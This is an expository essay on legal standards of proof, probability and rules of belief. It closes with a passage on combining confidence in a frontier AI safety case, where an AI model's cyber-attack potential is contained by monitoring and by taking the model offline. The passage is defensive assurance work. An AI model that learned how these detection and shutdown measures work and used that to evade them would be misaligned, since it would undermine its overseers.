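Supporters of likelihood ratios also use them to explain why statistics alone seem insufficient for a verdict. In a puzzle that Cohen published in 1977, the organizers of a rodeo know only that most of the crowd did not pay, and they sue one spectator. In Stefaniak and Urbaniak's version, 991 of 1,000 football fans got in without paying, and the defendant, Tom, is one of the fans. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.991, but few people would hold him liable. The evidence against every other fan is the same, so a threshold of 0.99 would make all 1,000 liable, including the nine who paid.

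Cheng argues that the number of gatecrashers would be the same whether or not Tom was one of them. If so, the statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way about Tom. The organizers therefore lose if the prior odds are even.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. Christian Dahlman argued in 2020 that the ratio is well above 1 on plausible assumptions. Suppose, for instance, that before anyone counted, it was equally likely that 991 fans or only 9 had sneaked in. The probability that 991 sneaked in is then 0.991 if Tom sneaked in and 0.009 if he paid, a ratio of about 110. Di Bello argued in another article that the ratio can take many values, depending on the background information, so strictly speaking it is unknown. Urbaniak and others dispute this.

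*Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (2020) raises a further difficulty. As more kinds of statistics point to the same defendant, it becomes harder to believe that a court must not rule against the defendant. But if each statistic had a likelihood ratio of 1 and they were independent, their combined ratio would also be 1, however many there were.

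## Comparing explanations, and taking the weakest link

One theory of legal proof, called relative plausibility, holds that judges and jurors compare the explanations that the two sides offer for the evidence and choose the more plausible one. On this theory, Tom should not have to pay if the court knows only that 991 of 1,000 football fans sneaked in, because it has no account of how he got in. A second theory, built on a logic with degrees of truth, holds that a conjunction is as believable as its least believable part. Both theories answer Cohen's difficulty about claims with several elements, and neither multiplies probabilities.

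### Whole accounts in place of elements

Pardo and Allen (2007), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, start from the observation that when several claims could explain something, people commonly infer the one that explains it best. If a newspaper reports that the Cubs won yesterday, for instance, readers infer that the Cubs won because a win best explains the report. At a trial, people look for the best explanation of all the evidence together. Di Bello reports that, on this theory, a good explanation is consistent and simple, fits what people already know, leaves no gaps and needs few unlikely assumptions.

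In a civil case, the plaintiff wins if her explanation is more plausible than the defendant's. The cyclist hit by a van might say that the company's driver was rushing through his deliveries and turned without looking. If this is true, so are both elements, that the driver was careless and that he was working for the company. Jurors compare her whole explanation with the company's, which might be that the driver had borrowed the van for the weekend. They never give each element its own degree of support, so they have nothing to multiply, which is why Pardo and Allen think the conjunction problem disappears.

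In a criminal case, the prosecution must offer a plausible account of guilt, and the jury should convict only if no plausible account of innocence remains. Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, discusses this theory under the name "no plausible alternative story". Under this standard, an account of guilt can be much better than the defense's and still fail, because the defense's account only has to be plausible.

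The criminal standard is still a problem when there are many alternative explanations. Suppose guilt has a probability of 0.6, and twenty different accounts of innocence have a probability of 0.02 each. A jury might reasonably find each account implausible and convict, even though the probability of innocence is 0.4.

Even a hostile blog post, Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025), acknowledges that the theory has a fair amount of support among American legal academics. The theory also has many critics. In *Clarifying Relative Plausibility*, Pardo and Allen reply to twenty commentaries on their main article, partly to clarify how much the conjunction problem matters.

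### Whether the problem returns

Adding detail to an explanation can make it more convincing but not more probable. Suppose a warehouse has burned down. "The owner set the fire for the insurance money, after losing his biggest customer" explains more of the evidence than "the owner set the fire" and makes a better story. But the shorter account is true whenever the longer one is.

A long account can still be more probable than a short rival. "Faulty wiring caused the fire" is short, but if investigators found new wiring and a puddle of gasoline, it is less probable than either account that blames the owner. The loss of probability appears when we compare an account with its own parts, and the elements of a legal claim are parts of the plaintiff's account.

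Much therefore depends on how plausibility relates to probability. Di Bello notes that Pardo and Allen don't want their theory to favor the less probable of two accounts. He thinks they would probably also accept that the more probable account is the more plausible. Plausibility would then rank accounts exactly as probability does, and judging each element could again conflict with judging the whole account. In the earlier fraud case, the buyer would have the more plausible position on each element but the less plausible account overall.

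In their reply to Pardo and Allen, Schwartz and Sober repeat their criticism that relative plausibility does not avoid the conjunction problem. They find the theory ambiguous and distinguish three possible meanings.

The theory could use ordinary probability without the threshold of 0.5. It would then resemble Cheng's comparison of the plaintiff's story with one rival at a time and lead to the same mistakes.

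Alternatively, jurors could assign probabilities to whole claims but not to elements. Schwartz and Sober think someone would have to explain how this is coherent. A juror who gives the cyclist's account a probability of 0.55 is committed to a probability of at least 0.55 that the driver was careless, so the elements have probabilities whether or not the juror considers them.

The remaining possibility is that plausibility follows its own rules. An account might then lose no plausibility by having many parts, but the theory's supporters would have to state those rules. They would also have to defend verdicts for accounts that are less probable than their rivals, which Pardo and Allen apparently want to avoid.

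Wittlin (2019), in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, agrees that both kinds of theory face the conjunction problem, but she doesn't think it seriously threatens the accuracy of trials. Her view is reasonable for ordinary lawsuits, where the disputed elements are few and tend to support each other, but it is less reassuring for claims with dozens of parts.

### Judging the whole case with probabilities

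Pardo and Allen remove the conflict between the two tests by having jurors judge the case once, as a whole. A probabilist can do this too, as the philosophers Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan also hold. Di Bello describes one rule on which the plaintiff wins if her entire account has a probability above 0.5, and another on which she wins if it is more probable than the defendant's. According to Wittlin, Pardo and Allen attack a narrow version of probabilism that uses only numbers and takes the evidence piece by piece, while most defenders since about 1980 have allowed more flexible methods.

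Di Bello concludes that judging the whole case solves the conjunction problem for both theories or for neither. But the choice between his two rules still matters. The cyclist, whose account had a probability of 0.49, loses under the first rule. Under the second, she wins against any single story the company can tell, but loses if the company is allowed to answer that either the driver was careful or he was not working for the company. Supporters of relative plausibility therefore have to decide whether an either-or answer counts as one explanation.

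The better argument for relative plausibility is that people can use it. Jurors have some idea of what makes an explanation good, but probability theory gives them little help in choosing a starting probability. Di Bello compares judgments of plausibility to the "fast and frugal" rules of thumb studied by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which usually give about the same answer as a full calculation with much less work. On this view, probability remains the standard for checking whether the shortcut has gone wrong, as it easily could with a long conjunction.

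Urbaniak complains that Allen treats plausibility as an undefined basic notion and so gives up the tools of probability theory. Urbaniak instead uses probability to define the conditions for a good account. The competing accounts must exclude each other, and it must be strongly plausible that at least one of them is true. An account of guilt must not lack evidence one would expect if it were true, such as a breath test in a drunk-driving case, or leave out details it ought to supply, such as how the attacker struck the victim. To prevail, it must be at least as probable as every other account of guilt and strongly plausible given all the information.

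These conditions would stop a court from accepting the submarine explanation in the lost ship case merely because every other specific one was even less likely. They also bring back an absolute threshold for the whole account, which a long account can fail even if each of its parts passes.

### Two descriptions of one process

In April 2026, Lazic argued that relative plausibility and probabilism do not compete. He borrows a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew between the task a system performs (the computational level), such as sorting numbers from low to high, and the steps it uses to perform it (the algorithmic level). Showing that one sorting method is slow doesn't show that the system isn't sorting. Similarly, Lazic thinks relative plausibility describes the task of a trial, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory supplies a method for doing it. Evidence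 that jurors never calculate probabilities would count only against that method.

To connect the two levels, he relies on a result that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox showed that if degrees of plausibility are numbers that meet a few consistency conditions, they can be rescaled to obey the laws of probability. One condition is that an assessor who can reach a conclusion by two routes, such as considering motive before opportunity or the reverse, must get the same result from both. The plausibility of one account relative to another is then their posterior odds, the ratio of their probabilities given the evidence.

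Lazic also suggests ways to quantify the qualities of a good explanation. Suppose the prosecution says the accused committed a murder alone, and the defense says six unconnected people did it together. Even if both accounts fit the evidence equally well, an assessor can divide the support for the second by a penalty for its complexity. Lazic proposes 15, the number of pairs among six people, as a possible minimum penalty. When evidence is missing, such as the body in a murder case, he raises the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 would reduce a ratio of 100 to 10.

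If this argument is right, it counts against the claim that relative plausibility escapes the conjunction problem. The laws Cox derived include the product rule, so the plausibility of two claims together depends on the plausibility of the first and that of the second given the first. Adding an uncertain part to an account therefore always lowers its plausibility.

The argument also reconciles relative plausibility with only some kinds of probabilism. Lazic compares the prosecution's account with one specific account from the defense. The two need not cover every possibility, so a plaintiff can win this comparison with an account whose probability is not above 0.5. A probabilist who requires a probability above 0.5 is performing a different task, because two methods differ in task if they rank the same numbers differently or give opposite verdicts on the same probabilities.

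### Clermont's minimum rule

Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, objects to probability for another reason, which is that it doesn't show how complete the evidence is. If the evidence about whether Dave committed an offense is thin but mostly points to him, someone forced to bet might put the probability at 0.8. They might give the same number if the evidence were nearly complete. Clermont therefore records belief and disbelief separately. In Dave's case, belief might be 0.4 and disbelief 0.1, with the remaining 0.5 uncommitted. Before any evidence arrives, belief and disbelief are both 0.

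A degree of belief, in this sense, is the extent to which the evidence has proved a claim. Clermont combines such degrees with two rules from multivalent logic, which allows a statement to be partly true:

Belief(A and B) = the smaller of Belief(A) and Belief(B)

Belief(A or B) = the larger of Belief(A) and Belief(B)

In *Death of paradox*, Clermont applies the first rule to a plaintiff who has proved fault and causation to 0.60 each. The conjunction is then also proved to 0.60, instead of the 0.36 that multiplication would give. The number of elements no longer matters, nor does their independence. If every element passes the standard of proof, the conjunction passes too, so this rule preserves conjunction closure. Clermont adds that the story of liability will be more believable than all the stories of non-liability combined. But his second rule combines those stories by taking the most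 believable one instead of adding them up.

Clermont justifies the minimum rule by separating two kinds of uncertainty. A coin toss is uncertain because it is random, and no further information would help. Uncertainty about Dave comes mostly from missing or unreliable evidence. Clermont argues that missing evidence is not a chance process and is no reason to lean either way. Giving a claim a probability of 0.8 means giving a probability of 0.2 that it is false, so an assessor who uses probabilities has turned some of this ignorance into disbelief. Multiplying the elements' probabilities then increases the disbelief with every element.

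*Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) similarly distinguishes the partial truth that a court finds from the probability that a lottery ticket will win. It also presents the rule as existing law, arguing that courts very clearly tell jurors to decide element by element. But in Schwartz and Sober's survey, only 11 of 47 sets of civil jury instructions clearly told jurors to find for a plaintiff who proves each element.

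The minimum rule makes sense for vague descriptions. If a day is warm to degree 0.6 and sunny to degree 0.6, we can reasonably call it warm and sunny to degree 0.6, because nothing remains to be found out. Some legal questions are partly like this, such as whether a driver's conduct was bad enough to count as careless. But whether the light on the tenant's staircase was out has a yes-or-no answer, and the court can get it wrong.

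Clermont's point about missing evidence is a good reason to leave some belief uncommitted, but it does not lead to the minimum rule. He takes the idea of uncommitted belief from Glenn Shafer's 1976 theory of evidence, in which independent items of evidence combine by multiplication. Suppose one witness testifies that the light was out and another that the landlord knew. Each has an independent 0.6 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable witness's testimony proves nothing either way. The testimony proves both elements only if both witnesses are reliable, so it proves the conjunction to degree 0.36. The other 0.64 stays uncommitted rather than becoming disbelief. The minimum rule would be correct if a single witness testified to both elements, because both would then depend on the same person's reliability.

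### Three elements and fifty

The tenant had to prove three elements, and the evidence supported each to 0.6. Under the minimum rule, the whole claim is also supported to 0.6, so the tenant wins. A plaintiff with fifty elements, each supported to 0.6, would also win.

How often such verdicts would be wrong depends on how often elements with this much support turn out to be true, because a degree of belief is not a frequency. If the evidence proves an element to degree 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 is disbelief, we might expect the element to be true 60 percent of the time. If much of the remaining 0.4 is uncommitted, the figure could be higher. The table shows how many verdicts for the plaintiff would be wrong if the elements are independent.

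| Number of elements | Belief under the minimum rule | Wrong verdicts per 100 if each element is true 60% of the time | 80% of the time | 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 78 | 49 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 99 | 89 | 18 |
| 50 | 0.6 | nearly 100 | nearly 100 | 64 |

With fifty elements at 60 percent each, the whole claim would be true about once in 120 billion cases. Most verdicts on fifty-element claims are wrong even in the last column, where almost all the uncommitted belief turns out in the plaintiff's favor.

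Dependence between the elements would lower these figures. But a conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable element, so an assessor who treats Clermont's minimum as the probability of the conjunction is assuming the most favorable kind of dependence. That assumption may be nearly true for a few elements of one event, but it would be surprising if it were for fifty separate facts.

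Clermont would reply that the table is suited to betting. Odds are for predicting what would happen if somebody revealed whether each element was true, and a court usually has to act without finding out. He thinks courts decide more accurately, and so reduce the harm from errors, if they follow beliefs. But a defendant who wrongly has to pay loses the money whether or not anyone discovers the mistake, and the accuracy of a court's decisions depends on how many of them match what happened.

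Clermont accepts some limits. He excludes lotteries because the odds are known and no evidence is missing, so the probabilities should be added and multiplied in the ordinary way. He also admits that a book with a thousand claims probably contains an error. In his view, the large number of claims is itself new evidence of a mistake, which can bring belief in the whole book below disbelief. This is sensible, but it means that the number of claims matters after all. He does not say how many claims are enough to have this effect, so a court considering fifty elements cannot tell whether to rely on the weakest one or to take their number into account.

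## Rules of belief that survive conjunction

The minimum rule keeps conjunction closure by giving up probability. Several philosophers have tried to keep both with rules that use an assessor's probabilities to determine which claims the assessor may believe.

### Ruling out possibilities

To apply one of these rules, an assessor lists possibilities of which exactly one is true, rules some of them out, and believes whatever holds in all the rest. Suppose a pump has stopped and a mechanic thinks there are four possible causes:

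- **A worn seal:** 0.6
- **A burnt-out motor:** 0.25
- **A blocked valve:** 0.1
- **A faulty gauge:** 0.05

If she rules out the valve and the gauge, she believes the cause is the seal or the motor. She also believes everything that follows from this, including that the valve is not blocked.

Conjunction closure is then automatic, because if two claims each hold in every remaining possibility, so does their conjunction. The same is true of a thousand claims. The mechanic's beliefs also cannot contradict each other, as long as she leaves at least one possibility open. Deciding which possibilities to rule out is the hard part.

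### A ratio to the most probable possibility

*Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (Lin and Kelly, 2012) compares each possibility with the most probable one. The assessor chooses a ratio above 1 and rules out a possibility if the most probable one is more than that many times as probable. At a ratio of 5, the mechanic rules out the valve and the gauge, because the seal is six times as probable as the valve and twelve times as probable as the gauge. She keeps the motor, because the seal is only 2.4 times as probable. Her strongest belief, that the cause is the seal or the motor, has a probability of 0.85.

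In a fair lottery every ticket is equally likely to win, so the rule excludes none of them, whatever the ratio. A person who follows the rule does not believe that any particular ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox does not arise.

The ratio gives only a weak guarantee about probability. Each excluded possibility has less than 1/r of the probability of the leading one, where r is the ratio. If the assessor excludes m possibilities, their total is less than m/r times the probability of what remains, so

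P(strongest belief) > r / (r + m)

For the mechanic this is 5/7, or about 0.71. The guarantee weakens as the number of excluded possibilities grows, and conjunctions produce many possibilities.

Twenty independent claims, each with probability 0.95, have more than a million possible combinations of true and false. As under Cheng's rule, the combination in which all are true beats every other one, here by at least 19 to 1. If a ratio of 10 is enough to rule out a combination, an assessor rules out all the others and believes all twenty claims, although the probability that they are all true is only 0.36.

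A higher ratio helps only somewhat. At 20, the assessor also keeps the combinations with exactly one false claim, so she believes that at most one claim is false, which has a probability of 0.74. For her belief to be at least 0.95 probable, she would need a ratio of at least 6,859, and a longer list would require a higher ratio.

The philosopher Isaac Levi had formulated the ratio rule earlier. Lin and Kelly note that he rejected it because he could find no justification for it in decision theory. They defend it on other grounds, mainly that it handles new evidence well.

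### Beliefs that survive new information

Hannes Leitgeb's rule asks how a belief would fare if the assessor learned more. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the definition. A claim X is stable for a threshold t, which is at least 0.5, if

P(X | E) > t for every E that is compatible with X and has a probability above 0

The assessor's strongest belief has to be stable, meaning that its probability stays above the threshold whatever she learns that is compatible with it. At a threshold of 0.5, an easy test is whether the least probable possibility she keeps is more probable than all the excluded ones combined. This test is enough because the worst news she could get is that the truth is either that possibility or one of those she excluded.

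"The seal or the motor" passes because the motor has a probability of 0.25 and the excluded causes total 0.15. If the mechanic learns that the seal is intact, her belief still has a probability of 0.25/0.4, or 0.625. "The seal" also passes, since 0.6 exceeds 0.4, as does "the seal, the motor or the valve", since 0.1 exceeds 0.05. Under Leitgeb's first version of the rule, from 2013, the mechanic must adopt the strongest stable claim, which here is that the seal is worn. Under his later version, the Humean thesis, she can choose any stable claim as her strongest belief, so if she wants a probability above 0.6, she can choose one of the two weaker claims.

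In a fair lottery, a group of tickets passes only if it contains every ticket, because any excluded ticket is as likely to win as any ticket in the group. The rule therefore avoids the lottery paradox in the same way as Lin and Kelly's rule.

The rule gives a very different result for the twenty claims. The claim that all twenty are true is not stable, because its probability is below 0.5. The claim that at most five are false has a probability of 0.9997, but it is not stable either. If the assessor learned that either claims 1 to 5 are the only false ones or more than five are false, the probability that at most five are false would drop below 1 in 1,000. This would be a bizarre thing to learn, but the rule counts every piece of information, however unlikely. If the assessor distinguishes all the combinations of true and false claims, the strongest stable claim is that at least one of the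 twenty is true.

Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, measured how cautious the rules are by finding how often each permits any belief that is not certain when probabilities are drawn at random. With four possibilities and a threshold of 0.9, a plain probability threshold does so 78 percent of the time, the ratio rule (with the corresponding ratio of 9) 54 percent, and the stability rule 16 percent. The stability rule's figure depends heavily on the threshold, and at 0.6 it is 84 percent. Leitgeb thinks the threshold for stability can always be 0.5, which answers much of the objection that the rule is too cautious when there are few possibilities, but even at 0.5 the rule still fails for the twenty claims.

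### Guilt as justified belief

In *Legal Proof Should Be Justified Belief of Guilt* (2025), the philosopher Mario Günther proposes that a court should convict exactly when it is justified in believing that the defendant is guilty. His test for justified belief is a refined version of stability. The probability of the court's strongest belief must stay above 0.5 given any information compatible with that belief, and must also reach a threshold that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, he puts this threshold at 10/11, or about 0.91. The court's strongest belief is the least probable stable claim that reaches the threshold.

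Günther's main example is a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners killed a guard. A video shows one man standing apart, but nobody can tell who he is, so the probability that each prisoner is guilty is 0.99. If the court learned that either prisoner 1 or prisoner 2 was the innocent one, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty would fall to 0.5. The belief that he is guilty is therefore not stable, and the court should acquit him. In a second version, there is no video, but the prison director says she saw prisoner 1 kill the guard, which also makes his guilt 0.99 probable. Here the court considers only two possibilities, that he did it and that he did not. No information compatible with his guilt lowers its probability, so the court should convict him.

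He also argues for conjunction closure directly. If a court is justified in believing each of three elements but not all three together, it is hard to explain either a conviction or an acquittal. His rule prevents this, but does so by making the elements harder to prove. Suppose three independent elements each have a probability of 0.95. The probability that all three are true is 0.857, which is below a threshold of 10/11. The next stable claim, that at most one element is false, has a probability of 0.993. This becomes the court's strongest belief, and it does not imply any particular element. The court is therefore not justified in believing any of the elements, even though each one's probability is above the threshold.

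That seems a sensible result for a criminal trial. The contrast between the video and the director is less secure, because it depends on how finely the court divides the possibilities. Suppose the court also distinguished 100 equally likely ways prisoner 1 might have killed the guard. Each would have a probability of 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.01 for innocence, and belief in his guilt would no longer be stable. Günther answers that the evidence determines which possibilities the court distinguishes. The director's testimony bears only on whether prisoner 1 killed the guard, so it gives no definite probability to any more specific possibility. But courts usually hear evidence about how a crime happened as well as who committed it.

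Günther accepts that his rule makes some courts less accurate. Convicting all 100 prisoners in the yard would produce 99 correct verdicts and one mistake. He thinks a court seeking the truth should still refuse, because it could not consistently believe that all of them are guilty while knowing that one is not.

### What would need explaining

Martin Smith's *The Logic of Epistemic Justification* bases justified belief on explanation instead of probability. On this account, which he calls normic, evidence justifies believing a claim if the claim's falsity would be abnormal given that evidence, meaning that it would need a special explanation. If a wall looks red but is not, there must be some reason, such as hidden red lighting. A winning lottery ticket needs no such explanation, since one of the tickets had to win. The evidence that a ticket will lose therefore doesn't justify believing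 that it will, however large the lottery.

Smith illustrates closure with three reliable friends, Jen, Bruce and Maude, who have each promised to come to a party. Each has a 0.95 probability of coming, independently of the others. With a threshold of 0.9, their host can believe that any given two will come (probability 0.9025), but not that all three will (0.857). On the normic account, she can believe that all three will come, because if they don't, at least one has broken a promise, and that needs an explanation such as illness or car trouble.

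The same reasoning applies to any number of guests. With a hundred, the probability that everyone comes is 0.006, and the host should expect about five absences. Each absence would still need its own explanation, so she remains justified in believing that there will be none. A caterer who relied on this belief and prepared exactly a hundred meals would almost certainly waste some.

Smith regards the dispute over closure as deadlocked and tries to avoid it by using another principle. If someone is justified in believing a claim, and that claim together with their evidence justifies a second claim, they are justified in believing the second. A threshold rule violates this principle. If the host adds "Jen will come" to her evidence, the probability that all three will come rises from 0.857 to 0.9025, which is now high enough for her to believe it. The principle fits how people reason from their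 beliefs, but it also requires the host to treat Jen's attendance as certain when it is only 95 percent likely. This is the "quick and dirty" bookkeeping that Makinson warned about.

Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow also use normality, but connect it to probability. *Epistemology Normalized* (2022) begins with Bjorn, whose cheap bathroom scale reads 175.4 pounds. He learns roughly what he weighs, because situations in which the scale is badly wrong are much less normal than those in which it is nearly right. Under their rule of belief, an assessor excludes every situation that is sufficiently less normal than some other situation compatible with the evidence. The assessor can believe whatever holds in all the remaining situations, and closure follows as before.

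Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, define normality relative to a question. One situation is at least as normal as another if the true answer in the first is at least as probable as the true answer in the second. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, give a short form of the resulting rule, on which a person keeps an answer if the more probable answers have a total probability below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the mechanic keeps the seal, the motor and the valve, since the two causes more probable than the valve add up to 0.85. She excludes the gauge because the other three add up to 0.95.

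Every belief under this rule has a probability at least as high as the threshold, because the strongest one does. For the twenty claims, an assessor with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the combinations with no, one or two false claims, so she believes that at most two are false, which has a probability of 0.92. She does not believe any individual claim, even though each has a probability above 0.92. A rule can satisfy both closure and a probability threshold, but only if a claim's probability alone does not determine whether the assessor may believe it.

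### How the question changes the answer

Every rule that uses probabilities depends on how the assessor divides up the possibilities. The table shows the strongest belief about the same twenty claims under three different questions. For the stability rule, it uses Leitgeb's first version with a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule | Which of the claims are true? | How many are false? | Are all of them true? |
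|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Kelly, ratio 10 | All are true (0.36) | At most three are false (0.98) | No belief either way |
| Stability, threshold 0.5 | They are not all false (nearly 1) | At most one is false (0.74) | At least one is false (0.64) |
| Goodman and Salow, threshold 0.9 | At most two are false (0.92) | At most two are false (0.92) | No belief either way |

Under Lin and Kelly's rule, an assessor who asks the first question believes the conjunction, and one who asks the third suspends judgment. If an assessor asks about a single claim, such as claim 7, all three rules permit believing it. Closure applies to beliefs that answer the same question, so an assessor cannot use it to combine the answers to twenty separate questions.

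Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, prove a series of theorems that count against requiring acceptance to stay the same whatever the question. They let acceptance depend on the question and treat the question as part of what it is to accept something.

Goodman and Salow go further and use it as their solution when beliefs cover many unrelated subjects. They imagine ten people who each flip a fair coin until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.95, someone who asks how many rounds the experiment will last believes that it will end within eight, but believes only that there will be between 1 and 70 tails. Someone who asks how many tails there will be believes that there will be between 2 and 18, but leaves open that the experiment will last 19 rounds. Neither question supports both precise beliefs, so nobody has to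 conjoin them.

They think ordinary talk about belief works this way, with the conversation supplying the question. If a fair coin is about to be flipped 100 times, people naturally believe it will not land heads more than 90 times. The rule lets an assessor believe this if the question is how many heads there will be, but not if the question is the exact sequence of heads and tails, because every sequence is equally probable and the rule excludes none.

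This is a plausible account of how people talk, but it is less useful to someone who has to act on all twenty claims. For that person, the relevant question is whether all of them are true. That question has only two possible answers, so Goodman and Salow's rule amounts to an absolute threshold for the whole conjunction. They say that explaining how context determines the question is an urgent problem for further research.

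The choice of question can also lead Lin and Kelly's rule to very improbable beliefs. In an example from Goodman and Salow, a deck of 52 cards has a 90 percent chance of being ordinary and a 10 percent chance of being a trick deck made up entirely of aces of spades. Someone about to draw a card asks both which deck it is and which card will come up. Each of the 52 answers with an ordinary deck has a probability of 0.9/52, or about 0.017. The trick deck has a probability of 0.1, nearly six times as much, so at a ratio of 5 it is the only answer left. Under the rule, this person should believe in the trick deck even though the odds against it are 9 to 1. With more kinds of card in the ordinary deck, the believed claim could be arbitrarily improbable.

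Defenders of the rule can reply that the person should ask only whether the deck is ordinary. The rule then gives the right answer at 9 to 1. But asking coarser questions causes trouble when the person draws a card.

### When new evidence arrives

A person who learns something new can update their probabilities and then apply the rule of belief, or revise their old beliefs directly. Lin and Kelly want both methods to produce the same beliefs. Otherwise, people who reason with accepted claims would have to keep going back to the probabilities, which would leave little point in accepting claims.

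Thresholds do badly here because they can make a person give up a belief when it becomes more probable. Take a lottery with three tickets, where ticket 1 wins with a probability of 0.5 and the others with 0.25 each. Suppose a person accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.75, and whatever follows from those claims. She accepts that tickets 2 and 3 will both lose, and so that ticket 1 will win. Then the organizers withdraw ticket 3. Ticket 1's probability of winning rises to 2/3, but ticket 2's probability of losing falls to 2/3, which is below the threshold, so she must stop believing that ticket 1 will win.

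Using a ratio avoids this, because withdrawing ticket 3 leaves the odds between the other two at 2 to 1. A person who believed at those odds that ticket 1 would win still believes it. More generally, under Lin and Kelly's rule, learning that a belief is true never changes the person's other beliefs about the answers. The rule therefore avoids the awkward case of the reviewer with a threshold of 0.95, who accepted a conjunction only after an inspection confirmed a claim she had already accepted.

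The drawback is that people sometimes give up a belief when they learn something compatible with it. The mechanic believed that the cause was the seal or the motor. If she finds that the seal is intact, the remaining probabilities are 0.625 for the motor, 0.25 for the valve and 0.125 for the gauge. None of these exceeds another by more than 5 to 1, so she goes back to considering all three instead of concluding that the cause is the motor. Lin and Kelly think this is right, because she believed "the seal or the motor" mainly because she suspected the seal.

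Goodman and Salow agree that someone can reasonably lose a belief after learning something that the belief allowed for. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. At a threshold of 0.99, an onlooker believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, the onlooker should believe only that it will land heads by the eighth, even though the earlier belief allowed for tails on the first flip.

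The standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after its three authors, requires a person who learns something compatible with their beliefs to keep them all, adding only the new information and what follows from the combination. Lin and Kelly prove that, for questions with three or more answers, no rule meeting some modest conditions can both obey this requirement and always give the same beliefs as updating the probabilities first and then forming beliefs from them.

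Leitgeb keeps the AGM requirement. A mechanic who follows his later version can go from believing "the seal or the motor" to believing "the motor", since the second belief is stable given what she has learned. But her strongest belief before the inspection had a probability of 0.85, and her strongest belief after it has a probability of only 0.625. As Mierzewski points out, she has to let her threshold for belief shift as the evidence comes in, and it is not clear why that would be rational unless she already accepts AGM. Leitgeb argues for AGM separately.

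Lin and Kelly's rule has difficulty with evidence that changes the odds between answers. Goodman and Salow describe a second deck, which has a 0.2 probability of being ordinary. Otherwise it is one of 52 equally likely trick decks, each consisting of a single card repeated 52 times. A person asks which of the 53 decks it is and applies the rule with a ratio of 3. She believes that the deck is ordinary, because the ordinary deck is 13 times as probable as any one trick deck. She then draws the four of hearts. The trick deck made of that card is now four times as probable as the ordinary deck, so she believes it is the trick deck instead. Any other card would have had the same effect, so she could foresee that she would reverse her belief, even though the probability that the deck is ordinary stays at 0.2. Goodman and Salow's own rule cannot produce such a guaranteed reversal if its threshold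 is above 0.5.

In Lin and Kelly's framework, new information in effect only excludes answers, so a defender can tell her to ask a finer question, about both the deck and the card. Each trick deck is then four times as probable as each combination of the ordinary deck and a particular card. She believes from the start that the deck is a trick one, which has a probability of 0.8, and drawing a card does not reverse this belief. But the same kind of question made a trick deck believable in the first example, where its probability was only 10 percent. The coarser question led to the more probable belief in that example and the finer one does in this case, so a defender cannot simply recommend one kind of question.

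## Combining confidence in a structured safety case

An assessor deciding whether to approve a system wants to know how probable the top claim of its safety case is. Engineers have proposed several ways to calculate this probability from the confidence in the subclaims, and the choice of method can affect the result more than the input figures do.

### An AI model and new kinds of cyber attack

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried two of these calculations on an inability case, which argued that an AI model could not help anyone carry out cyber attacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so part of the case relied on the developer's response to new ones. It claimed that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims supported this:

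- **Detection:** monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- **Revision:** staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- **Removal:** the developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims rested on evidence and on a sideclaim, for instance that a test of the shutdown procedure was representative of a real emergency. Another sideclaim was that the three steps would follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave each of these seven components an invented probability to illustrate the method.

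| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the three products gives a confidence of about 0.22, or 0.17 with the last sideclaim, estimated at 0.8, included. The doubts in the three steps are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44. They add up to 1.15, which is more than 1, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

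These results are low because the invented figures were low. The more important finding, which doesn't depend on those figures, is that an overall confidence of 95 percent requires about 99.3 percent in each of the seven components, whichever of the two calculations the assessor uses. Barrett and colleagues expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims. The seven components are also only a fragment of the full case, and 95 percent may be too low if the possible harm is severe.

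To find out what figures an assessor might realistically start from, they also had 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimate the probability that each of eight objections to the case was justified. For seven of the objections, the average was between 62 and 73 percent. The objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, for example, averaged 69 percent. This is weak evidence, since the model was small and the developer had not yet tried to answer the objections, but it suggests how far a first draft may be from 99.3 percent.

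The calculation was more useful for deciding what to fix first. In the example, answering an objection to the monitoring would raise the 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall figure from 0.17 to 0.25. Answering an objection to the shutdown test would raise the overall figure only to 0.20.

Even with correct inputs, the product would be only a lower limit on the probability of meeting the seven-day deadline. If detection took two days and revision took three, the first subclaim would be false, but the developer could still take the model offline in time.

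### Why Bloomfield and Rushby dropped the two calculations

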